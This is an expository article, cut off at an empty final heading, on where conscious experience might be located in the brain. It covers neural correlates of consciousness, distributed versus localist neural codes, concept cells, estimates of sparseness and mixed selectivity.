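# Distributed representation and the problem of locating conscious experience in the brain

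## What it means to locate an experience in the brain

The neuroscience of consciousness studies how experiences depend on the brain, and one of its central questions is where in the brain they are located. Suppose a woman sees a friend's face across a street. Something in her brain makes the difference between experiencing the face and not experiencing it. Some researchers would locate this difference in a small group of cells, others in a region at the back of the brain or in signalling between many regions, and a few think the question has no exact answer. The way brains represent things complicates all of these answers. Brains represent most things by patterns of activity across many cells, and most of those cells help represent many things, so there may be no cell in the woman's brain that stands only for her friend.

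Here, "experience" means what it is like to see the face. *Consciousness science* (2025), an overview of the field, distinguishes this felt side, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, from what a person can do with conscious content, such as report it or reason about it. Experimenters mostly infer the felt side from people's reports, so the two are hard to separate in practice.

### Neurons, spikes and cortical areas

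A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends signals on. Its usual output is the spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels along a fibre towards other cells. A neuron's spikes are all much alike, but their timing and number vary. The number of spikes per second is the neuron's firing rate. When experimenters report that a neuron responds to faces, they mean that its firing rate changes, usually upward, when a face appears.

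The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. Neuroscientists divide it into areas, patches whose neurons have similar connections and respond to similar things. The visual cortex, at the back of the head, contains many of these areas. Light from the friend's face strikes the retina, which sends signals through the thalamus, a cluster of cell groups deep in the middle of the brain, to V1, the first cortical area for vision. *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (Crick and Koch, 1990) outlines the visual areas beyond V1 in the macaque monkey, which has perhaps two dozen visual areas in all. Neurons in V1 respond to simple features, such as an edge at a certain angle, in a tiny part of the visual field. Neurons in higher areas respond to more complex features, such as aspects of faces, over much larger parts of the field. Many of the neurons that respond to faces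 lie in the inferior temporal cortex, towards the lower side of the brain. One area deals mainly with motion and depth, and another mainly with colour and shape. As of 1990, nobody had found a single area whose neurons correspond to everything a person sees.

The medial temporal lobe, on the inner side of the temporal lobe, contains the hippocampus and is important for memory. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is important for planning, holding things in mind and deciding what to report. The cerebellum sits beneath the back of the cortex and has many more neurons than the cortex. Yet according to *Consciousness science*, it is well established that the thalamus and cortex together are strongly involved in consciousness and that the cerebellum is not, so having many neurons is evidently not enough for consciousness.

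### The neural correlate of consciousness

Crick and Koch outlined the visual system as part of a larger argument that neuroscientists, most of whom then left consciousness alone, should start studying it at the level of neurons. They declined to define consciousness, to avoid doing so prematurely. They assumed instead that at any moment some active neurons correlate with consciousness while others do not, and asked how the two groups might differ in location, cell type, connections or manner of firing. They proposed that the correlated neurons oscillate together at roughly 40 to 70 cycles a second. That proposal has since lost most of its support, but researchers have continued to search for the neural correlates of consciousness, or NCCs.

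*A framework for consciousness* (Crick and Koch, 2003) described the neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) as the smallest set of neuronal events that gives rise to a specific aspect of a conscious percept. The philosopher David Chalmers had already given a more careful definition in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?* (2000). He defined the NCC of a content as a minimal neural system such that, under conditions C, whenever the system represents that content, the person is conscious of it. Researchers still build on these definitions. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026) defines NCCs as the minimal neural mechanisms jointly sufficient for a particular conscious percept.

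A set of mechanisms is sufficient for the sight of the face if the sight always accompanies their activity. Chalmers did not require the mechanisms to be necessary as well, because an experience such as pain might have two neural correlates, each able to produce it, and neither would then be necessary. The word "jointly" allows for several mechanisms, perhaps in different areas, that produce the experience together when none of them would do so alone. The definition therefore gives no reason to assume at the outset that the correlate is one compact spot.

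Sufficiency alone is too weak a condition, since the state of the woman's whole brain suffices for her experience. The correlate must therefore also be "minimal", which excludes any part that can be left out while the remainder still suffices. Redundancy complicates this. If many cells in an area carry the same content and their activity is perfectly correlated, each small group of them might count as a minimal system. Chalmers suggested taking the whole set of such groups as the correlate in that case.

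An NCC is sufficient for an experience only under the conditions C, which include having the rest of a working brain around it. Hardly anybody believes that an inferior temporal cortex, removed and kept alive on its own, would see a face if someone put it into the right state. Chalmers called everything that an experience physically requires its total NCC, and the part that correlates with the experience while the rest functions normally its core NCC. Researchers are looking for the core NCC. Chalmers's conditions C allow unusual stimuli and limited electrical or magnetic stimulation of the brain. They exclude lesions, because damage changes the brain's architecture and may change which part of it is the correlate.

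Finally, the correlate belongs to a particular content, such as this face rather than a house or a patch of red. Chalmers required the neural system to represent the same content that the person experiences. An arbitrary brain state that happened to accompany the sight of faces would be much less useful, because nobody could predict from it which brain state would accompany the sight of something new.

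Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, objected that the definition picks out a system with a state sufficient for an experience, which gives the correlate of a capacity rather than of the experience itself. The woman has the relevant system all day, but she sees her friend for two seconds. Klein, Hohwy and Bayne, in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, accept that the word "correlate" leaves open whether brain activity causes experience or is identical with it, which is why researchers value the word. But they think the framework still presupposes that consciousness is made up of separate parts. They call this the Lite-Brite model, after a toy in which coloured pegs light up separately on a board. If seeing a face is not a separate part of consciousness, it may have no separate correlate.

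### Content and level

Researchers distinguish the content of consciousness, which is what a person is conscious of, from its level, which is how awake or conscious the person is overall. As the woman watches the street, the contents of her consciousness change from a bus to a face while its level stays roughly constant. Under deep anaesthesia, the level falls and there are no contents. Researchers still disagree about whether levels form a single scale and whether level and content can be cleanly separated.

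Being conscious at all and having a particular experience can have different neural correlates, and confusing them has led to bad answers about where experience is located. One traditional answer was the arousal system of the brainstem, without which nobody stays awake. Crick and Koch compared this to believing that the characteristic part of a television set is its electrical supply. The comparison is fair if the question is why someone sees a face and not a bus, but less obviously fair if the question is why they experience anything. *Consciousness science* reports a continuing debate about whether the brainstem systems only enable consciousness or form part of its material basis.

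### Enabling conditions, causes, constituents and consequences

The debate about the brainstem depends on a distinction that also applies to the content of experience. Brain activity can relate to the sight of the face in at least four ways.

An enabling condition must hold for the experience to occur but does not make it an experience of a face. The beating of the heart is an obvious example. Chalmers pointed out a less obvious possibility, that a candidate correlate might yield experience only while some other area, possibly one that receives its output, is working properly. That other area could be only an enabling condition. A cause comes earlier and brings the experience about, as activity in the retina does when light from the face reaches it. A constituent is activity that the experience consists of. A consequence comes afterwards, when the woman stores the face in memory, says the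 friend's name or raises her hand to wave.

Michel and Lau (2020), in *On the dangers of conflating strong and weak versions of a theory*, use water to explain what a constituent is. Water is H2O, and nothing made of other ingredients is water. A neural state that constituted seeing the face in this strict sense would be both necessary and sufficient for seeing it. This is a much stronger claim than calling the state an NCC, which only has to be sufficient. Michel and Lau also distinguish constituents and NCCs from markers, which are signs that help a doctor tell whether a patient is conscious but may be quite remote from whatever makes the patient conscious.

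Correlation alone does not show which of these roles a given activity plays. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception from neural correlates of reporting* describes a prerequisite of perception as necessary but not sufficient for it, and a consequence as sufficient but not necessary. In this literature, "sufficient" means only that the experience reliably goes with the activity. For example, if a burst of activity occurs only when someone commits a consciously seen face to memory, then the burst guarantees that the person saw a face. A consequence can therefore look like an NCC until someone finds a case in which the experience occurs without it.

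*Using multivariate decoding to go beyond contrastive analyses in consciousness research* describes an experiment that recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) while varying what people expected to see. A signal about 100 milliseconds after the stimulus differed between seen and unseen stimuli only when people had no expectation of the stimulus. A later signal, the P300, correlated with awareness only when people still had to enter the stimulus into working memory. A signal at 200 to 300 milliseconds correlated with conscious perception in every condition. This made it the best candidate for the neural correlate of the experience, with the earlier signal reflecting a prerequisite and the P300 a consequence. The inference assumes that the experience stayed the same while the expectations changed.

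Even perfect experiments of this kind might not reveal the constituents. Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, illustrates this with Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower until it falls. The standing tower is the experience, and each block is an activity that correlates with it. Suppose an experimenter could switch off the activities one at a time, reversibly, and stop just before the experience vanished. The remaining activities would be minimally sufficient for the experience. But some of them might be necessary to the experience without being part of it, and some of the activities already switched off might have been constituents that others could replace. The minimally sufficient set could therefore be larger or smaller than the set of constituents. Miller thinks that switching some activities off while inducing others could identify a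 few constituents, but not all of them.

### Four meanings of "located in"

With these distinctions in hand, the claim that consciousness of a face "is located in X" turns out to have at least four meanings.

The claim that a woman's experience of seeing a face is located in X, a part of her brain, can mean that X carries the information, so that someone recording from X could work out that she was looking at a face, or whose face it was. It can mean that X is needed, so that she would not see the face without it. It can mean that X is sufficient given the rest of the brain, so that she would see the face if X had the right activity and the rest of her brain was normal. Or it can mean that the experience occurs in X, in the sense that the activity there constitutes it. People who claim to have located consciousness do not always make clear which of these they mean, and evidence for one is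 often poor evidence for another.

When a woman looks at her friend's face, all the visual information she receives about it passes through her retinas, and she needs that information to see the face on this occasion. In ordinary viewing, retinal activity even predicts fairly well what she will see. Chalmers remarked that if researchers looked only at ordinary viewing, every stage from the retina to the inferior temporal cortex might pass for a correlate of the experience. Only unusual cases distinguish these stages. Yet the experience does not occur in the retina, and one sign of this is that she can see the same face in a dream, with her eyes shut.

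One good reply is that the retina carries the information in the wrong form. Crick and Koch made this reply precise with a test for what they called explicit representation. A single layer of artificial neurons cannot tell from the activity of retinal neurons whether a face is present, but it can from activity in the right part of the inferior temporal cortex. Crick and Koch added that explicit representation is necessary but not sufficient for an NCC, so a brain area could pass the test and still not be where the experience occurs.

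The same problem arises at the other end of the process. When the woman calls out her friend's name, the neurons that control her lips and tongue carry information about whose face she saw, because she would have called out a different name if she had seen a different friend. But nobody concludes from this that she sees the face with the part of her brain that moves her mouth.

It is also unclear whether carrying information amounts to representing anything. *Locating representations in the brain*, an introduction to a collection of papers by philosophers and neuroscientists, notes that many things in nature vary together without one being about the other. A tree's rings correspond to the passing of the seasons, but showing that they represent time takes further argument. A claim that neurons represent a face also needs more than a correlation, perhaps an account of how the rest of the brain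 uses their activity.

### Four positions and four questions

One answer to the question about the friend's face is that the experience is located in individual neurons. Some defenders of this view mean cells that respond to one particular person, while others go as far as to say that a complete experience occurs inside a single cell.

Others hold that each content is conscious where the brain codes it, so that the colour of the face is conscious in one area and its movement in another. On this view, a content does not have to reach anywhere else before the person experiences it.

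Defenders of the network position think that an experience arises only when neurons in several areas of the brain affect one another. They disagree about what this interaction must achieve. Some think, for example, that it must broadcast information across the brain, while others think it must form a single whole from parts that constrain each other.

Sceptics deny that an experience has an exact location. Blackmore (2015), in *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, predicts that researchers will never find the correlates they are looking for, because the search is based on a misguided theory of consciousness.

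These positions differ on four questions, and experiments provide evidence on each. The first is whether the activity of single neurons depends on what a person sees or only on what is in front of their eyes. To test this, experimenters compare activity when a person perceives a picture with activity when the same picture goes unperceived. In some experiments, they infer perception without asking for a report.

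Much of the dispute over whether the front of the cortex contributes to experience, or only the back, depends on whether information about a face in some brain area shows that the experience of the face arises there. Stockart and colleagues find no consensus on this question after three decades of mapping.

Damage to a brain area can show whether an experience depends on it, and stimulation can show whether activity there is enough to produce the experience. But either may also change how other areas work.

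Different neurons code the colour, shape and movement of the friend's face, and it is disputed whether a single experience of all three requires those neurons to affect one another.

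## How neurons share the representation of a concept

Recordings show that real brains fall between two extremes in how neurons represent a concept, and that regions differ in where they fall. At one extreme, the woman who sees her friend across the street would have one neuron for each person she knows, and an experimenter could locate her representation of the friend by finding the right neuron. At the other, every neuron in some region would help represent every person, so no neuron there would be specific to the friend.

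### Localist, sparse and dense codes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the definitions that most researchers still use. It describes networks of simple units, each of which, rather like a neuron, becomes active depending on the signals it receives from other units. In a localist representation (the paper's term is "local"), each item has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each item corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many items. Both parts of this second definition are necessary, because a thousand neurons that represented one friend and nothing else would still be a localist code with many redundant copies.

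A distributed code is sparse if each item activates only a small fraction of the neurons, and dense if each item activates a large fraction, such as half.

A group of 100 neurons, each either active or silent, can represent 100 items if each item has its own neuron. If each item instead corresponds to a set of exactly 5 active neurons, the number of possible sets is (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), or 75,287,520. Each neuron belongs to 3,764,376 of these sets, the number of ways to choose the other 4 neurons from the remaining 99. If any number of neurons may be active, there are 2<sup>100</sup> patterns, about 10<sup>30</sup>, and each neuron is active in half of them.

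In a population of 100 neurons, two random patterns with 5 active neurons each share 0.25 active neurons on average, because each active neuron in the first has a 5 percent chance of being active in the second. About 77 percent of such pairs share none. Two random dense patterns, with about 50 active neurons each, share about 25 on average.

These numbers are upper limits. Many of the 75 million patterns differ from one another by a single neuron, and real neurons are noisy, so a brain could not reliably use every pattern for a different concept. But even a tiny fraction of the patterns could represent far more than 100 concepts.

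### Benefits and costs of shared neurons

A localist network has trouble adding new concepts because each one needs a spare unit with suitable connections. Hinton and colleagues imagined a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others. The chance that even one of these units is connected to a particular set of six others is one in a million. A distributed network doesn't need a spare unit because it can make small changes to many existing connections until a new pattern of activity becomes stable.

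When the patterns for two concepts share neurons, some of what the network learns about one carries over to the other. Hinton and colleagues give the example of someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions and then thinks it more likely that gorillas do. Suppose the pattern for chimpanzees has five active neurons, and the pattern for gorillas has three of those five and two others. All of these neurons connect to another neuron that represents liking onions, and the connection strengths start at zero. To learn the fact, the network raises the strength of the connection from each chimpanzee neuron by 0.2. The chimpanzee pattern now sends a total signal of 1. The gorilla pattern sends 0.6, although nobody has taught the network anything about gorillas, and a random pattern sends 0.05 on average. A localist network would change only the chimpanzee unit's connections, so it would need an extra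 process to carry the fact over to gorillas.

Overlap does harm when the facts differ. Suppose the network next learns that gibbons do not like onions, and that gibbons activate the same three shared neurons plus two of their own. Their pattern sends 0.6, and the network lowers each of its five connections by 0.12 to bring this down to zero. The signal for gorillas falls to 0.24, which is sensible, because liking onions now looks more like a quirk of chimpanzees. But the signal for chimpanzees also falls, to 0.64, though what the network had learned about them was correct. This unwanted change is called interference. Training the network on both facts repairs it, by moving the knowledge towards the neurons that distinguish chimpanzees from gibbons. Patterns with no neurons in common would avoid interference but lose the automatic generalisation.

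Sharing also makes a concept's representation fail gradually as neurons die. In the localist code for 100 items, the death of one neuron destroys the representation of one item. In the code with 5 active neurons, it removes one of the five from 5 percent of the patterns. Suppose the brain uses 10,000 of the possible patterns, chosen at random. If one of the friend's five neurons dies, the chance that another pattern in use contains the remaining four is about 1.3 percent, so those four still nearly always identify her. If a second one dies, the chance that another pattern in use contains the remaining three is about 46 percent.

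Hinton and colleagues showed that neurons that each respond to many things can together give a more precise representation than neurons that respond to few. Suppose a surface is covered with many overlapping circles, and each circle has a unit that becomes active when a dot falls anywhere inside it. As the dot moves, the set of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a circle, and it crosses more edges if the circles are larger. With *n* units, zones of radius *r* and a space of *k* dimensions, the accuracy is proportional to *n* × *r*<sup>*k*−1</sup>. A short edge in three-dimensional space has six dimensions, including its position and orientation, so doubling the radius makes the code for it 32 times as accurate. The gain disappears when several dots are close together, because they fall into the same circles.

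Hinton and colleagues point out that a pattern in a distributed network does not exist anywhere when it is not active. The network keeps its knowledge in the strengths of its connections, and each connection helps to store many patterns, so nobody can point to the place where the memory of one item is. This applies to what the woman knows about her friend while she is thinking of something else. When she looks at the friend, however, a pattern is active in particular neurons.

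### Mixed selectivity

A neuron has mixed selectivity if its firing depends on a combination of several variables. Other neurons can extract more information from the combined activity of such neurons, even though the firing of one alone doesn't reveal the value of any single variable. An example with two yes-or-no variables shows this.

Suppose a face is either the friend's or a stranger's, and either smiling or not. These four cases can be split into two pairs in three ways. One split separates friend from stranger, and another separates smiling from unsmiling. The third groups the unsmiling friend with the smiling stranger, and the smiling friend with the unsmiling stranger. Logicians call this third split exclusive-or, because it picks out the cases in which exactly one of the statements "the face is the friend's" and "the face is smiling" is true.

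Suppose a receiving neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers call this a linear readout. If one input comes from a neuron that is active for the friend and the other from a neuron that is active for smiles, the readout can make either of the first two splits by ignoring one input. It cannot make the exclusive-or split. It must stay silent for the unsmiling stranger, when both inputs are zero, so its threshold cannot be below zero. It must fire for the unsmiling friend and for the smiling stranger, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the two weights together also exceed the threshold, so the readout fires for the smiling friend, when it should be silent. The same contradiction arises if it must fire for the opposite pair of cases.

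Adding a neuron that is active only when friend and smile occur together solves the problem. The readout can then give the first two neurons a weight of 1 and the new one a weight of −2, and fire if the weighted sum exceeds one half.

| Face | Friend neuron | Smile neuron | Conjunction neuron | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, not smiling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friend, not smiling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
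| Stranger, smiling | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Friend, smiling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Geometrically, the first two neurons place the four cases at the corners of a square, where no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The conjunction neuron adds a third dimension and moves one corner out of the square's plane, so a second plane can pass between the pairs. This is what researchers mean when they say that mixed selectivity makes a code high-dimensional. A neuron that only added the friend signal to the smile signal would leave all four points on a single plane, which is why *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) attributes the advantage to nonlinear mixing.

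Giving every conjunction its own neuron would take far too many neurons, since 20 yes-or-no variables already have more than a million combinations. Hinton, in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, asks whether anyone has a neuron for a big yellow Volkswagen, and if so whether the brain set it aside in advance or made it on the spot. Fewer neurons can supply many dimensions if they respond to varied, partial mixtures of the variables. Conjunctions also make it harder to generalise. A readout that relies on a neuron for the friend smiling will miss her when she stops, whereas one that has learned to use a neuron for the friend alone will still recognise her. However, when two faces are in view, the activity of separate friend and smile neurons does not show which of the two is smiling.

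### Concept cells

In 1967 Jerzy Konorski suggested that the brain has "gnostic" neurons, each of which responds to one complex thing such as a face. They are better known as grandmother cells, Jerry Lettvin's name for them. In 2005 Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues described neurons that at first sight look just like grandmother cells (*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*).

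The experimenters worked with eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe to help doctors find where their seizures began. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, the experimenters showed several views of each person or thing that had produced a response. They recorded from 993 units, each a set of spikes that they attributed to one neuron or to a few neighbouring neurons they could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to different pictures of the same person or thing.

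One unit in the hippocampus fired at all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, usually with a handful of spikes. It was nearly silent for most of the other 80 pictures and did not respond to the ones that showed Aniston with Brad Pitt. Another unit fired at photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. A third responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, but the patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house. In this case, at least, the response matched what the patient thought the picture showed. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells. Whether they fire only when the patient is conscious of the picture is a separate question from what they code for.

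Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not believe that they had found one neuron for each person. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or things. The sessions were also so short that the researchers could test only a tiny part of what a patient knows. If each cell responded to only one person or thing, they would have been extremely unlikely to show the right picture.

### How many neurons serve one concept?

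In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues estimated sparseness, the fraction of all stored items to which a neuron responds. A grandmother cell in a brain that stores *U* items has a sparseness of 1/*U*, and a neuron in a fully distributed code has a sparseness of one half. They recorded 1,425 units in 34 sessions with 11 patients, with an average of 42 units and 88 pictures per session. If each unit responded to only one of 10,000 items, they should have found a responding unit in about one session out of three, but they found about eight per session.

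The estimate is based on the assumptions that a neuron either responds to a picture or does not, that the pictures are independent of one another, and that the neurons are too, except where the same pictures drive them. It also requires that all the recorded neurons have the same sparseness, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely before the data are considered. If a neuron then responds to *s* of *S* pictures, the probability of this result for a given sparseness *a* is proportional to *a*<sup>*s*</sup>(1 − *a*)<sup>*S*−*s*</sup>, which makes some values of *a* more plausible than others. Waydo and colleagues extended the calculation to whole sessions, so that neurons that never responded also counted as evidence.

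Waydo and colleagues estimated the share of neurons in the medial temporal lobes that respond to a typical picture. With a strict criterion for a response, the mean estimate was 0.54 percent and the most likely value was 0.23 percent. With a looser criterion, the figures were 1.2 and 0.70 percent. The researchers concluded that the true share most likely lies between 0.2 and 1 percent. If the medial temporal lobes on both sides contain about a billion neurons, as they assumed, a typical picture activates about 5 million neurons at 0.54 percent and a little over 2 million at 0.23 percent. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 of them at 0.54 percent.

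Nobody has counted either of these numbers, and Waydo and colleagues regarded their estimate of sparseness as an upper bound. Most neurons near an electrode stay silent throughout a session and never enter the data. The patients also saw familiar people and places, which may evoke more responses than other things. But the estimate could also be too low, since some of the recorded cells may have nothing to do with representing objects. Leaving out half of the unresponsive units raised the mean estimates to 0.9 and 1.8 percent. Alternatively, the cells may register how recent or familiar something is. A neuron might then respond to only one or a few of perhaps several hundred things the system is tracking, though a typical picture would still activate millions of neurons.

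The assumption that all the neurons are equally sparse looks doubtful. With a sparseness of 0.54 percent, the model predicts 15.9 responding units and 17.9 pictures that evoke a response in an average session. The experimenters found a similar number of pictures, 16.4, but only 7.9 responding units, so the responses seem to be concentrated in fewer cells than the model implies. The number of objects per neuron may therefore vary widely around the average of 50 to 150.

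Even so, the code in the medial temporal lobe is much sparser than the codes in some visual areas. Waydo and colleagues cite a mean sparseness of about 33 percent in recordings from the superior temporal sulcus of monkeys, a groove in the temporal lobe where many neurons respond to faces.

### The same concept in different contexts

The woman may see her friend at work one day and at dinner the next. If her neurons coded each combination of person and occasion, she would need different cells for the two meetings. Earlier evidence suggested that context mostly doesn't affect human concept cells. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, looked for neurons that do respond to context.

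Researchers recorded from 3,109 neurons in 16 patients. On each trial the patient read a question that set the context, such as "Bigger?" or "Older?", then saw two pictures and chose the one that answered it. While the pictures were on the screen, the firing of 597 neurons depended on which picture it was, and that of 200 depended on the question. Only 73 neurons were in both groups. One neuron fired at a biscuit whatever the question, and another fired at every picture after "Older?". The researchers had chosen pictures known to evoke responses, so the figure of 597 does not show how common such neurons are.

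Only 50 neurons responded to particular combinations of picture and question, such as a train after "Brighter?". These are conjunction neurons, like the one in the example of the smiling friend. Chance would have produced only about three, but they were still a small minority. Most of the cells instead resembled the separate friend and smile neurons. Decoding showed the advantage of this arrangement, because a program trained to identify the question from the firing during some pictures could also identify it during others.

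The two groups of neurons still worked together. After the experiment had paired pictures with questions, the firing of picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which is next to the hippocampus, predicted the firing of question neurons in the hippocampus tens of milliseconds later. Bausch and colleagues suggest that these links let a picture call up its context, and the other way round, without the brain needing a separate cell for every pairing.

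### Can one neuron have a meaning of its own?

In *A theory of the brain*, Roy (2012) argues that the brain uses localist codes almost everywhere, and cites concept cells as part of the evidence. Roy accepts that a concept cell may respond to many things. On this view, a cell is localist if its activity has a meaning by itself, whatever the other cells are doing. The main example is a well-known artificial network for reading words, in which units for letters activate units for words. The unit for an initial T responds to every word that begins with T, but it stands for one thing, the letter. Likewise, a concept cell might stand for something shared by the things it responds to. Roy mentions one that fired at the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower, and another that fired at a spider and a snake.

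Roy also relies on an experiment in which patients saw two pictures on top of each other. The firing of four neurons, each of which responded to a different picture, controlled how visible the two pictures were. By concentrating on one picture, the patients brought it fully into view in 596 of 864 trials. Roy argues that if a computer can use a cell's firing to detect what a patient is thinking of, the cell must have a meaning of its own. But the experimenters had picked the four pictures in advance, so a neuron's firing only had to distinguish its picture from three others. In everyday life the same firing would be less informative. With a sparseness of 0.54 percent, it would narrow 10,000 possible things down to 54. Two cells firing together would usually identify the right one, provided the things they responded to were otherwise unrelated.

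In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), Plaut and McClelland had already discussed the same reading network in reply to the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who had defended grandmother cells. They say that a code is localist or distributed only relative to a set of items. The letter units, for example, are localist for letters but distributed for words. If the items are the people and objects that someone knows, then a neuron that responds to 50 or 150 of them belongs to a distributed code, even if it also stands for some feature they share. Roy's disagreement with Plaut and McClelland is therefore largely about what to call the same facts.

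Plaut and McClelland also disagree with localists on substance. They doubt that localists can specify the one thing a neuron is supposed to stand for, because an experimenter would have to test a cell on everything to know that it responds to only one thing. They cite a study of monkeys in which one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to just one of 27 faces, and point out that it might also have responded to faces outside the test, or to a part of that face that other faces share. A later localist paper, *Researchers keep rejecting grandmother cells*, objects that the main evidence against such cells comes from tests with unfamiliar things, for which nobody should expect a dedicated cell. That objection has little force against the human recordings, because the patients saw celebrities and landmarks they knew.

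Plaut and McClelland also distinguish activity from knowledge. In the reading network, the knowledge that "time" is a word is stored entirely in the connections of one unit, so the network no longer treats "time" as a word if that unit is removed. Strong selectivity in a recorded neuron does not show that knowledge is localised in this way. Showing that would require removing the neurons and finding that one concept had disappeared while similar ones survived.

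Roy replied that these objections are mostly theoretical, and pointed to a comment by McClelland about place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. McClelland had written that the same place cell can represent very different places in different environments. Roy took this as an inadvertent admission that single cells represent places. But the comment fits McClelland's view better, because if a cell's firing indicates one place in this room and another place next door, nobody can interpret it without knowing which room the animal is in.

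### Specialised regions with unspecialised neurons

Concept cells were found in one part of the human brain. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, by Posani, Wang and colleagues (first posted in 2024, published in *Nature* in July 2026), covers a much wider sample in mice, with more than 14,000 units from 43 regions of the cortex. The mice saw an image on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to move it to the centre for a water reward. During each block of trials, the image appeared on one side 80 percent of the time, so the mice could learn which side to expect.

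For each neuron, Posani and colleagues estimated how strongly its firing depended on eight variables, including the side and contrast of the image, the mouse's choice, and the movement of its whiskers. They treated each neuron's eight estimates as a point in eight-dimensional space. If a region contained distinct types of specialized neurons, its points should form separate clusters. Because a computer program will find apparent clusters in almost any set of points, they compared the real neurons with artificial ones drawn from a single smooth distribution with the same average and spread. They applied this test to regions with at least 50 suitable neurons.

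In the 2024 analysis, neurons fell into groups in only three regions, the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and part of the primary area for touch. Even there, the groups were not what the regions' names might suggest. In the visual area, some groups depended mainly on whisker movement or on which side the image usually appeared. Neurons in the other regions also differed greatly, but they did not form groups.

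The clusters became weaker and the code gained dimensions from sensory regions to regions concerned with decisions. These trends are related because varied neurons provide more dimensions. If a region's neurons formed two groups, each made up of neurons that behaved alike, the region could do no more than the friend neuron and the smile neuron did, so it could not support exclusive-or. In every region, the measure of how many splits a linear readout could make was above 90 percent of its maximum.

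This is strong evidence that neurons don't divide neatly into specialists, but only for one task in one species. On average, the 2024 model accounted for 16 percent of the variation in a neuron's firing, so it may have missed some structure. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Stefano Fusi, who helped to lead the study, said that neurons might behave differently in more emotional, real-world situations. The study also provides little evidence about concept cells, because the 43 regions did not include the hippocampus and the task did not test whether mice recognised familiar individuals.

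Posani and colleagues also found differences between regions. When they pooled neurons from several regions concerned with touch and movement, clusters appeared, although none of those regions had clusters of its own. Clusters also appeared across the cortex as a whole. Regions with strong anatomical connections tended to have similar average responses. According to the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, the researchers could use a neuron's responses to tell with surprising accuracy which large module of the cortex it belonged to. Posani compares this to a map of voters, where whole districts lean one way although people on the same street disagree.

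In 1986, Hinton and colleagues expected the brain to have separate modules for very different kinds of thing, with distributed codes inside each module, an arrangement they called "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy* (Posani, 2026) reports that neurons across the whole mouse cortex form groups with different selectivity, and that these groups follow the anatomical connections between regions. Within a single region, such groups are rare and limited to the primary sensory areas. A region can therefore specialise in one kind of information even when nobody can sort its neurons into groups that carry different parts of that information.

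## The case for individual neurons

People who locate experience in individual neurons may be making either of two claims. The first is that a small number of highly selective neurons determine what a person experiences. When the woman sees her friend, a few of her neurons would represent the friend's mouth, hair and smile, and what she sees would depend on which of them fire. The second is that the whole experience occurs inside one neuron. Neither claim implies the other, because a thousand neurons might determine what she sees without any of them having an experience, and a single neuron might have her whole experience even if it also fires for many other faces.

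### A few selective neurons

The physiologist Horace Barlow made the best-known case for selective neurons in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), as five "dogmas" that he admitted were speculative. First, understanding the nervous system requires looking at how cells affect one another, and not at anything larger or smaller. Second, the senses represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. Third, development and experience match each neuron's "trigger feature", the pattern that makes it fire, to redundant patterns, meaning roughly those whose parts tend to occur together. Fourth, perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. Fifth, faster firing in such a neuron corresponds to greater certainty that its feature is present.

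The dogmas support one another. Eyes, nose and mouth nearly always appear together, so one neuron can represent the combination in place of many neurons for the parts, and fewer neurons need to fire.

In 1890 William James considered whether all of a person's consciousness might be attached to a single "pontifical" cell. Barlow proposed a group of "cardinal cells" instead. Edwards (2016) recounts in *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input* that Barlow doubted a grandmother was important enough to have her own cell. Perhaps a thousand cardinal cells would represent her, each standing for one aspect, such as her nose. The same cells could help to represent other people, much as one word can appear in many sentences.

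Cardinal cells therefore form a sparse distributed code, and Barlow's doctrine is compatible with distributed representation. But the doctrine requires each neuron to have a meaning of its own, so it fits concept cells better than it fits neurons with mixed selectivity, such as most of those that Posani and colleagues recorded in mice.

The vision scientist David Marr accepted part of Barlow's reasoning. Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* quotes Marr's remark that "there is nothing else looking at what the cells are doing", which makes the cells the ultimate correlates of perception. But Marr objected that a description of the cells leaves out the theory of what they compute.

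Crick and Koch searched for neurons that correlate with consciousness, and one of their candidates was the pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the cortex. These cells have a long branch reaching up towards the cortical surface and tend to fire in bursts. Sevush (2005), in *Single-Neuron Theory of Consciousness*, cites Crick as one of several researchers who had given them a central role. But even if experiments showed that a special class of neurons is the correlate of seeing a face, it would not follow that any one of them sees a face by itself.

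### A whole experience in one cell

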